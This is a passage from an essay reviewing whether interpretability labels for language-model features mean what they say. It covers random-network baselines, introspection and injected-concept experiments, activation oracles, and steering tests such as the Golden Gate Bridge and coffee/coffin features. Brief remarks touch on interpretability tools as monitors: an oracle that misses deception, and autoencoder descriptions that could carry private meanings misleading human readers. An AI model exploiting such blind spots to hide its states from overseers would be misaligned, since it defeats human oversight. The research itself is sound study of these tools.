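Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activity spread across different tokens. In the trained models, the spread increased in later layers, and some features had both a wide spread and a good label. In the random networks, most features were active on only one or a few tokens, and the more widely spread ones tended to have worse labels. The Golden Gate Bridge feature, which responds to mentions of the bridge in Greek and Korean and to a photograph of it, doesn't look like a typical feature of a random network.

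A good score on a random network shows that a label can correctly describe when a feature is active even if training has given the feature no function. "The word 'papers'" correctly describes one of these features, just as "wide in wet years" correctly describes a tree ring. But on the view that training gives features meaning, neither the feature nor the ring has any meaning for the description to report.

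The results from random networks take away a reason for believing the labels for trained models, but they don't give much reason to think those labels are false or to conclude that they are projections. Suppose 90% of the features that have content get a good score, and so do 85% of those that don't. A good score then multiplies the odds that a feature has content by 0.90/0.85, or about 1.06, which is hardly any evidence. Heap and colleagues acknowledge that SAEs may well capture things in trained models that random ones lack.

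Korznikov and colleagues randomised part of the SAE and left the language model unchanged. In one version, they started each decoder direction at a random value and kept its cosine similarity to that value at 0.8 or higher throughout training, which is within about 37 degrees. Labels for these features scored 0.88 on average, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary SAE on the same model, Gemma 2 2B.

This result is less damaging than it sounds, because a direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting value can still have 36% of its squared length at right angles to that value, so training could still have changed it substantially. Training could also change the encoder, which determines when a feature is active. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the encoder's directions at random values instead, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7. That is still surprisingly many for untrained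 directions, though some of the dictionary's 73,728 features will match a human theme by chance.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data made from 3,200 known directions, some much more common than others. Three of the four designs recovered only 7–9% of the directions, mainly the most common ones, even though the rebuilt vectors accounted for about 71% of the variance. They present their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as proof that SAEs fail.

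### Human and non-human concepts

A label can also project by attributing the wrong content to a feature that does have content. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, calls a concept human if at least one person uses it and can communicate about it. He sets two conditions for part of a network to represent a concept. The part must be active on examples of the concept, and removing or changing the part must remove or change the concept's role in the network's predictions. Automated label scores test only the first condition.

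Freiesleben finds the evidence for neurons like the "airplane" one weak on both counts. Researchers scored each match by dividing the area where the neuron's region and the concept's region overlapped by the total area the two covered. If two regions of 100 pixels each share only 8, the score is 8/192, or about 4%, which was enough for the researchers to say the neuron detected the concept. The best example they showed scored 30%, which would mean sharing about 46 pixels. In a follow-up study, removing such neurons reduced the network's accuracy on the relevant class by only about 8% on average, though by 50% in one extreme case.

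He thinks networks probably learn some human concepts and some that people don't use. Engineers often reuse parts of a network for a new task, which wouldn't work if it had learned only the quirks of its original data. But adding invisible noise to a photograph of a panda can make a network classify it as a gibbon, so the network must be relying on something that people don't use. A network might recognise sweaters by a texture that reliably appears in photographs of them. Anyone who looked at the photographs would label the feature "sweater", and would discover the mistake only if they showed the network something else with the same texture, such as a cushion.

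According to Freiesleben's summary, the philosopher Florian Boge argues that networks develop "functional concept proxies" rather than concepts. These proxies function like a particular concept in some contexts but lack its meaning and its connections to other concepts. A proxy for "bridge" might help a model continue a travel guide but not help it infer that closing a bridge will make the ferries busier. The label "bridge" would then imply connections that the feature doesn't have. Researchers could check by removing the feature and asking the model about the ferries. If its answers got worse, the proxy would seem much more like the concept.

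Räz adds that a network's representation of one concept may depend on all the others it has learned. He illustrates this with colour words, whose boundaries shift when a language has more or fewer of them. Some languages use one word for both green and blue. An English speaker who had heard such a word only on sunny days at the beach would translate it as "blue", and would be puzzled when someone used it for grass.

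Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that the meaning features get from training may be partly alien to us, and Cappelen and Dever raise the same possibility. A label could still be accurate, just as "green or blue" correctly translates a colour word that has no everyday English equivalent. It would be a worse problem if a feature had a meaning that nobody could describe, even at length. Researchers might never notice, because they would have set the feature aside as uninterpretable.

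In *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly that interpretability research depends on "ontological scaffolds", categories and labels that people supply and then mistake for the model's own. Their main example is an Anthropic study of how a Claude model completes the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". To make sense of the computation, the researchers grouped features by hand into clusters such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Even with this grouping, the method gave a readable account for only about 35% of prompts. Pafla and colleagues borrow the term "inscription error" for imposing one's assumptions on a system and then reading them back as if they were discoveries.

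Interpreters could read their own concepts into a model when they group its features by hand. But the Anthropic researchers also changed some of the features to see whether the effects matched their account. Those experiments could have gone against them, as the evidence from Othello-GPT went against the labels "black" and "white". The objection is much stronger when the only evidence for a label is a score that a random network can match.

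### When the model supplies the label

If interpreters read their own concepts into a model, it might be better to have the model describe its own states. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) reports experiments, first published in 2025, in which Anthropic planted a state in a Claude model and asked the model about it. To make a state for a word such as "bread", Lindsey recorded the model's activations after the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activations for other words. He then added the result to the model's activations while asking the model whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about.

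At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injected state and named it correctly about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. Lindsey counted a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the word. Otherwise, the injection might have made the model say "bread", and the model could then have inferred the injection from its own answer.

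Lindsey also injected random vectors, the counterpart to Heap's random networks. They had to be much stronger to have any effect, and even then the model reported an injected thought in only 9 of 100 trials. When it did, it named a topic. The words it gave for these and some other vectors with no known meaning included "mirror", "water" and "Pennsylvania", with no obvious pattern. Lindsey suspects that the model made them up.

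Even when the model names the injected concept correctly, this is limited evidence about what the vector represents, because the correct answer is defined as the word the researcher used to make the vector. If the vector actually represents text about baking, the model and the researcher can both call it "bread" and both be slightly wrong. The question also encourages a one-word answer. In the prompt reproduced in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), the researcher says they will inject "a thought about a specific word" in half of the trials. This wording would make it hard for a model to report that its state corresponds to no single word.

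Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models. Qwen3-235B reported an injection 53.9% of the time at its best layer, but named the right concept at most 13.9% of the time at any layer. Of the wrong concepts it named, 74.8% were "apple". If its answers had been based on the content of the state, its mistakes should have been related to the injected concept, such as "cake" for "bread".

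They conclude that the models can detect that something unusual has happened but have little access to what it is. They think the models name the concept correctly because the injection itself makes them more likely to talk about it. Correct answers became much rarer when the researchers stopped the injection before the model began to reply. If they are right, the model's label adds little to what researchers could learn by steering the model and reading its output.

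Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found more evidence that models have some access to the content of an injected concept. They injected one of nine concepts into a smaller Qwen model during an earlier part of a conversation, stopped the injection, and then asked the model to choose the concept from a list. Perfect answers would carry log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits, of information about which of the nine equally likely concepts they had injected. They recovered as much as 1.66 bits by reading the model's preferred answer from a layer just before the output. The model nearly always identified "programming", but never "cats" or "bread".

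That was the best result from 24 versions of the prompt. Lederman and Mahowald object that the experiment doesn't clearly distinguish recognising a concept from being more inclined to mention it. The bad lot problem also arises again, because the model could choose only from a list of concepts that people had thought of.

Other researchers train models to describe activations. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), one language model receives another's activations at certain positions in its prompt, along with a question about them in ordinary English. Its training tasks include predicting the words before or after a passage and answering questions about a chatbot's instructions. An oracle has an advantage over a person reading a list of passages because it works from the activations themselves. But the text determines the right answers to many of these tasks, so the oracle may learn to describe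 what the other model was reading rather than what that model's state represents.

Some evidence supports this worry. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) reports that, on some tasks, the activations gave a describing model no information that it couldn't have got from the original text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey from November, still lists it as a challenge to tell whether such models explain the activations or exploit shortcuts. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) examines the opposite failure, in which a describing model, or oracle, consistently misses a particular concept. An oracle's failure to mention deception would therefore be weak evidence that the model it describes wasn't representing it.

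Anthropic's natural language autoencoders have a better check built in, because a second model has to rebuild the activations from the description. A vague or invented description should make the rebuilding less accurate. But as the two models train together, words could in principle take on private meanings, so that "apple" stood for something unrelated to fruit. The second model would then rebuild the activations accurately from a description that misleads human readers.

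A label can still reflect the researchers' concepts even if the model wrote it. The main problem is that researchers who correct a model's description of its own state usually have only their own label to go on, whereas someone who corrects a child for calling a cake "bread" can see the cake. Learning words from people is a smaller problem, since people use ordinary words to describe unfamiliar things. A model's label would be more persuasive if it named a category that no researcher had considered, and the category then predicted the activations better than theirs. If Othello-GPT could talk, and had proposed "mine" and "yours" to researchers who were still looking for black and white, they could have tested the suggestion with a new set of probes.

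## What steering a feature shows about its meaning

Researchers often use steering to check a label, whether a person or a model wrote it. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, write that successful steering would confirm a feature's "ground truth" label. As an argument about reference, the reasoning runs:

1. Turning up feature F makes the model's output concern G.
2. The best explanation is that F means G.
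3. So F refers to G.

The Golden Gate Bridge feature gives the argument some support. Templeton and colleagues chose the label before they steered the model, and the steered model then talked about the bridge. A label picked at random would almost never match what the model talked about, but this label could match even if the feature didn't refer to the bridge.

### From talk about the bridge to a feature about the bridge

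Someone has to judge what the output is about. Golden Gate Claude's love story was about a car that longs to cross the bridge, so a reader who didn't know the label might say it was about longing, or cars. Language models now do much of this judging, and they make mistakes. Jørgensen and Hansen found several outputs that clearly matched a feature's label but scored zero on whether they included the concept. Those mistakes counted against the labels, but a judge who knows the label and looks for signs of it could easily find the concept in outputs that don't include it.

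Even if everyone agrees that the output is about the bridge, the feature may only make words such as "Golden", "Gate" and "bridge" more likely by raising the scores the model gives them at its last layer. Once the model had written those words, it would tend to stay on the subject, because it continues its own text coherently. Of the five candidate contents for the feature, an instruction to produce words about the bridge predicts the steering result at least as well as the bridge itself does.

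The strength of the steering also limits what it shows about the feature's normal role. Templeton and colleagues clamped the feature to ten times its highest observed value, so the later layers received activations that they would not normally receive. Overload can't easily explain why the model talked about this particular bridge, but it might explain why the bridge crowded out other topics.

The most famous output, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge", is also false. Someone who thought about the bridge all day might mention it constantly, but they wouldn't normally claim to be it. The reply shows that the feature can cause talk of the bridge, but not that the model represents a fact about it. To show that, researchers would need to see the model use such a fact, for instance by working out the bridge's age from the year it opened. The reply's falsity doesn't count against the label, since people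 can also use a concept in false statements.

Even if steering shows what a feature means, it can't establish what the feature refers to. If another planet had a duplicate of the Golden Gate Bridge, only the feature's history could make it refer to the one in San Francisco.

### Coffee, coffins and caskets

In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tried to reproduce Anthropic's results using public SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. Each of the model's 32 layers had its own SAE with 32,768 features, and a language model had written the labels. A steering coefficient of 0 leaves the model unchanged, while positive values turn a feature up and negative values turn it down.

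Some features behaved as their labels suggested. One in layer 18, "mentions of coffee and related terms", was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese. Without steering, the model continued "My favorite drink is" with a margarita. With a steering coefficient of 2, the continuation was coffee. Ronge and colleagues also gave the model a sentence about part of a Swedish breakfast that grows mainly in Brazil. The model normally wrote "100% Arabica coffee", but at −2 it wrote "100% natural" and went on to vitamins and protein. When they turned up a more abstract feature, for regret and sadness, the model wrote that the best thing that ever happened to it was "the day I lost my sight".

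A feature in layer 29 had the label "references to coffee", but it was also active on "coffin". Ronge and colleagues therefore tried a sentence about a funeral that ended with five people lowering something. The model normally continued with "coffin". When they steered the feature at −20, the model wrote "casket" instead.

The feature probably represents the token "coff", or helps the model write it, because with the feature turned down the model described the same scene and left out only the word that begins with "coff". Turning down a feature about coffee should have made no difference to a funeral scene, and turning down one about burial should have removed "casket" as well. One sentence at a high coefficient would be weak evidence on its own, but it agrees with the earlier evidence from the activations.

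Turning a feature up can hide this kind of error. Another feature had a label about the word "Morocco" and related concepts, but it was also active on "morsel" and "morals". At a coefficient of 10, the model named Morocco instead of Algeria as a country in North Africa, as expected from the label. At 15, it continued "My day starts" with "in the morning", wrote "morning" twice more and never mentioned Morocco. The mistake couldn't be seen from the question about North Africa, because Morocco was also the obvious answer containing "mor".

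The label "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences" is harder to correct. The feature was also active on a photographer's exposure settings. At a steering coefficient of −10, the model wrote that a photographer can change the "way a picture looks", where it had previously written "exposure". This suggests that the feature represents the word "exposure". But in a passage about chemistry experiments, the same coefficient removed advice about protective glasses, although the original advice didn't contain that word. The feature may combine several related things, or the steering may have had side effects.

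Ronge and colleagues also found that steering was fragile. It tended to cause chaos in early layers and have little effect in late ones. Steering with a tennis feature at a coefficient of 1 changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer, and it became tennis at 2. A feature for the effects of coffee on health made the model choose coffee at 5 but hot tea at 6, and by 8 its grammar was getting worse. A feature for "pigeons and airborne topics" changed the model's example of a bird from a hummingbird to an American robin, which was still its answer at 10.

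These oddities are weaker evidence against the labels than the coffin is. The outputs were all generated with the same random seed, so a switch from baseball to soccer might be due to chance. Ronge and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't have the resources to test a representative sample. Their examples show that a label can fail, but not how often labels fail or that Anthropic's label for the bridge feature is wrong.

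Even a label that passes a steering test may not be specific to one feature. Ronge and colleagues found more than 150 features with "coffee" in their labels, five of them in layer 18. They chose ten terms to suit each of the five labels, such as "latte art" for the one about cafés. The intended feature was the most active in only two of the five groups of terms. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise reports that features close in direction to a probe for the desired behaviour tend to steer about equally well. If steering with one coffee feature makes a model talk about coffee, steering with its neighbours might do the same.

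Ronge and colleagues conclude that safety research should worry less about what a feature represents and more about whether people can predict the effects of changing it. They compare this to approving a drug after trials show that it works, even if nobody fully understands how. That seems reasonable for safety, but reliable control wouldn't settle the question about meaning, because a drug can reliably relieve pain without being about pain.

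### Features that track inputs and features that drive outputs

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared SAE steering with simpler ways of getting a model to mention something. They tested two Gemma 2 models, with 500 concepts for each layer they studied. A language model rated each output from 0 to 2 for including the concept (c), following the user's instruction (i) and being fluent (f). The overall score was the harmonic mean:

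$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

An output rated 2, 2 and 1 would score 1.5 overall, and an output rated 0 on any of the three would score 0. This penalises steering that fills the output with a topic without responding to the user.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 |
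| SAE features | 0.165 |

The difference-in-means method takes the average activations on text that contains a concept, subtracts the average on text that doesn't, and steers with the result. It is much simpler than training an SAE but did better. Wu and colleagues think poor labels partly caused the SAEs' low scores. They also found that, with every method, stronger steering made the model worse at following instructions.

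These scores measure how well a method controls the model, not whether a feature means what its label says. Jørgensen and Hansen point out that prompting has an unfair advantage because developers train these models to follow prompts. A feature can also represent something even if steering it is a poor way to make the model talk about that thing.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, explain some of the poor results by distinguishing input features, which mainly track the model's input, from output features, which mainly affect its output. They convert a feature's direction directly into scores for the tokens in the model's vocabulary and list the top 20 to find which words the feature is associated with. A feature's input score is the share of its most strongly activating tokens that are also on this list. Its output score measures how much turning the feature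 up raises the chance that the model's next token is on the list.

One feature in an early layer had a high input score, 0.82, because it was active on the word "primary", but its output score was almost zero. When Arad and colleagues turned it up far enough to have an effect, the model wrote "school" over and over. A feature in a later layer had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. At the right strength, it led the model to write about a girl with messy hair in a crowd. At a higher strength, the model just repeated "hair".

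The "primary" feature fails as a steering tool, but the failure is useful evidence about its meaning. "School" is a sensible word to write after "primary", so the model behaved as if it had just read "primary", as we would expect if the feature represented that word's presence in the text. The hair feature steers far better, but the tokens that activated it most strongly weren't on its list of hair words. The label "hair" describes what the feature makes the model write, but may not describe what the feature responds to.

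Few features scored high on both measures. High input scores appeared mostly in the first half of the model and high output scores in the last third, while features in between tended to score low on both. The Golden Gate Bridge feature came from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, yet its label fits both the text that activates it and the text that steering it produces. That makes it look unusual, though Arad and colleagues' scores only compare individual tokens and could miss a feature tied to a whole topic.

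Arad and colleagues report that after they discard features with low output scores, SAE steering scores two to three times as high on AxBench as in Wu and colleagues' published results. Their scores were already higher than Wu and colleagues' when they repeated the experiment without discarding any features. Compared with that repeat, the strictest filter raised scores by about 86% in one layer and 21% in the other.

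Other results also suggest that a feature can have a good description of its inputs and still not affect outputs as expected. When Wu and colleagues chose SAE features by how well they detected each concept in labelled examples, detection improved from 0.695 to 0.917 (guessing scores 0.5), but the steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* found a rank correlation of only about 0.3 between interpretability and steering performance. If there are no ties, the two rankings agree on about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% for unrelated rankings.

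Jørgensen and Hansen's results are more encouraging for labels. They matched SAE features to the tags that people had put on posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. A feature that was often active in posts tagged "baseball" might get that label. Steering with these labeled features worked nearly as well as LoRA on AxBench, though not as well as prompting. They also checked each feature's effect on the output before accepting it, but leaving out this check made little difference, so the labels predicted the effects of steering even when they were based only on what activated the features.

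The results probably differ because a tag describes the topic of a whole post, so their method favours features that follow topics over features that follow single words. They also kept only the 50 best matches at a time, so their results tell us little about the average feature. But the results do suggest that the match between label and output in the Golden Gate Bridge study was not a coincidence.

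### Swapping Texas for California

If someone forces the needle of a fuel gauge to "empty", the driver may stop at the next petrol station without mentioning fuel. Stopping is better evidence of what the needle means to the driver than talking about fuel would be, because it depends on what the driver knows about cars, fuel and petrol stations. Researchers can steer a feature in a language model and look for the same kind of effect.

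The best example is in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), an Anthropic paper that examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model produced "Austin", and the researchers wanted to know whether it had used the intermediate step that Dallas is in Texas or had memorised the answer.

Lindsey and colleagues traced the steps using a method from a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*. The method builds a replacement model by substituting more readable components for parts of the original. They grouped the resulting features by hand, then tested the account on the original model.

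For the main test, the researchers ran the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features seemed to represent California. They then ran the Dallas sentence again with the Texas features turned down and the California features turned up, and the model answered "Sacramento".

If the California features had only made the model more likely to talk about California, it would have predicted "California", or perhaps "Los Angeles". To get "Sacramento", the model had to combine the new state with the request for a capital, which was still in the sentence. The California features played the same role as the Texas features had, and their effect depended on how the rest of the model used them. The edits to single squares in Othello-GPT are similar evidence, because they changed which moves the model predicted elsewhere on the board.

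Other interventions fit the same account. When Lindsey and colleagues turned down the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened but the "say a capital" group hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they turned down the "say a capital" group instead, the model continued with something that wasn't a capital. They had settled on their labels and groups before seeing any of these results, so they couldn't have adjusted the labels to fit.

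Word association could still explain "Sacramento". Suppose the California features add 2 points each to "California", "Los Angeles" and "Sacramento", and the request for a capital adds 2 points each to "Austin", "Albany" and "Sacramento". "Sacramento" then has the highest score, 4 points, although the model has only added up two lists of associated words. Researchers could test this by beginning the text with a story in which Texas has moved its capital to Houston and California has moved its capital to Fresno. If swapping the features then produced "Fresno", word association would be a poor explanation, because "Sacramento" would still have the stronger associations.

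Lindsey and colleagues found that the model used a shortcut from Dallas to Austin as well as the two-step route, and the cases they published are ones where their method succeeded. *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* describes similar swaps on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model. Early and late layers in that model seemed to differ in what carried over from one example to another. The paper's author has low confidence that the findings extend to longer reasoning.

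A feature can also affect the output through planning and still represent something about the text, such as a word. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it" and whose second ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the second line had begun. Lindsey and colleagues turned these features down and turned up one for "green", which changed the ending only when they did it at the line break. This is strong evidence that the model planned the ending. But the "rabbit" feature may represent the word and not the animal, since the model needed a rhyme.

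The California features are better candidates for having content about the world, because the model used them to get from one fact about a place to another. But a model that had learned only what people write about California would give the same answer. So the swap is good evidence that the features have content, but weaker evidence that they refer to the state itself.

### Controls for a steering test

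In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) apply standards from research on causation to claims like these. If a feature is active whenever a model refuses a request, the two are correlated, but something else may cause both. If turning the feature up makes the model refuse, the feature can affect refusals on the prompts tested. Joshi and colleagues argue that neither result identifies the feature's exact meaning or shows that it is *the* mechanism for refusing. They think stronger evidence is needed to show what the model would have done with a particular request if the feature had been different.

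Several explanations may fit equally well until someone runs the right test. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings, one magnetised, that look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. Similarly, "coffee" and "coff" were both good labels for the feature in layer 29 until Ronge and colleagues tested it with the word "coffin".

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) ran more careful tests in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*. They used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 Small should complete with "Mary". They tested whether an SAE's features were sufficient for the task by replacing the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction of them, and whether the features were necessary by removing what the SAE had captured. They also edited features to change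 one detail, such as a name.

To estimate how well a good set of features could do, they made a second set by averaging the model's activations over sentences with known names and word order. Some SAEs trained on sentences from the task allowed edits about as effective as those made with this second set, which makes a fairly strong case for those SAEs' features. But researchers can only make this comparison if they already know which details the model uses.

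Together with the failures described above, this work suggests several controls for a steering test that is meant to support a label:

1. Choose the label before steering, and write down what should change and what should stay the same.
2. Include prompts where rival labels predict different outputs, as "coffee" and "coff" do at a funeral.
3. Turn the feature down where it is normally active, as well as up where it isn't.
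4. Use strengths that the feature reaches on ordinary text, and report the results at every strength tried.
5. Steer with random directions of the same length, with neighbouring features, and with a direction made from labelled examples.
6. Use many prompts and random seeds, and ask judges what each output is about without showing them the label.
7. Look for an effect that the model could produce only by combining the feature with other information.

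The original test of the Golden Gate Bridge feature met part of the first condition, because the researchers had already chosen the label. In a better test, researchers would find a feature for the Brooklyn Bridge and swap the two features at ordinary strengths in a passage about walking across the Golden Gate Bridge. If the passage ended with a question about when the bridge opened, the model's answer should change from 1937 to 1883. Its answer to a question about the water below should change from the Golden Gate strait to the East River, and its answer to a question about the weather on the walk should stay the same.
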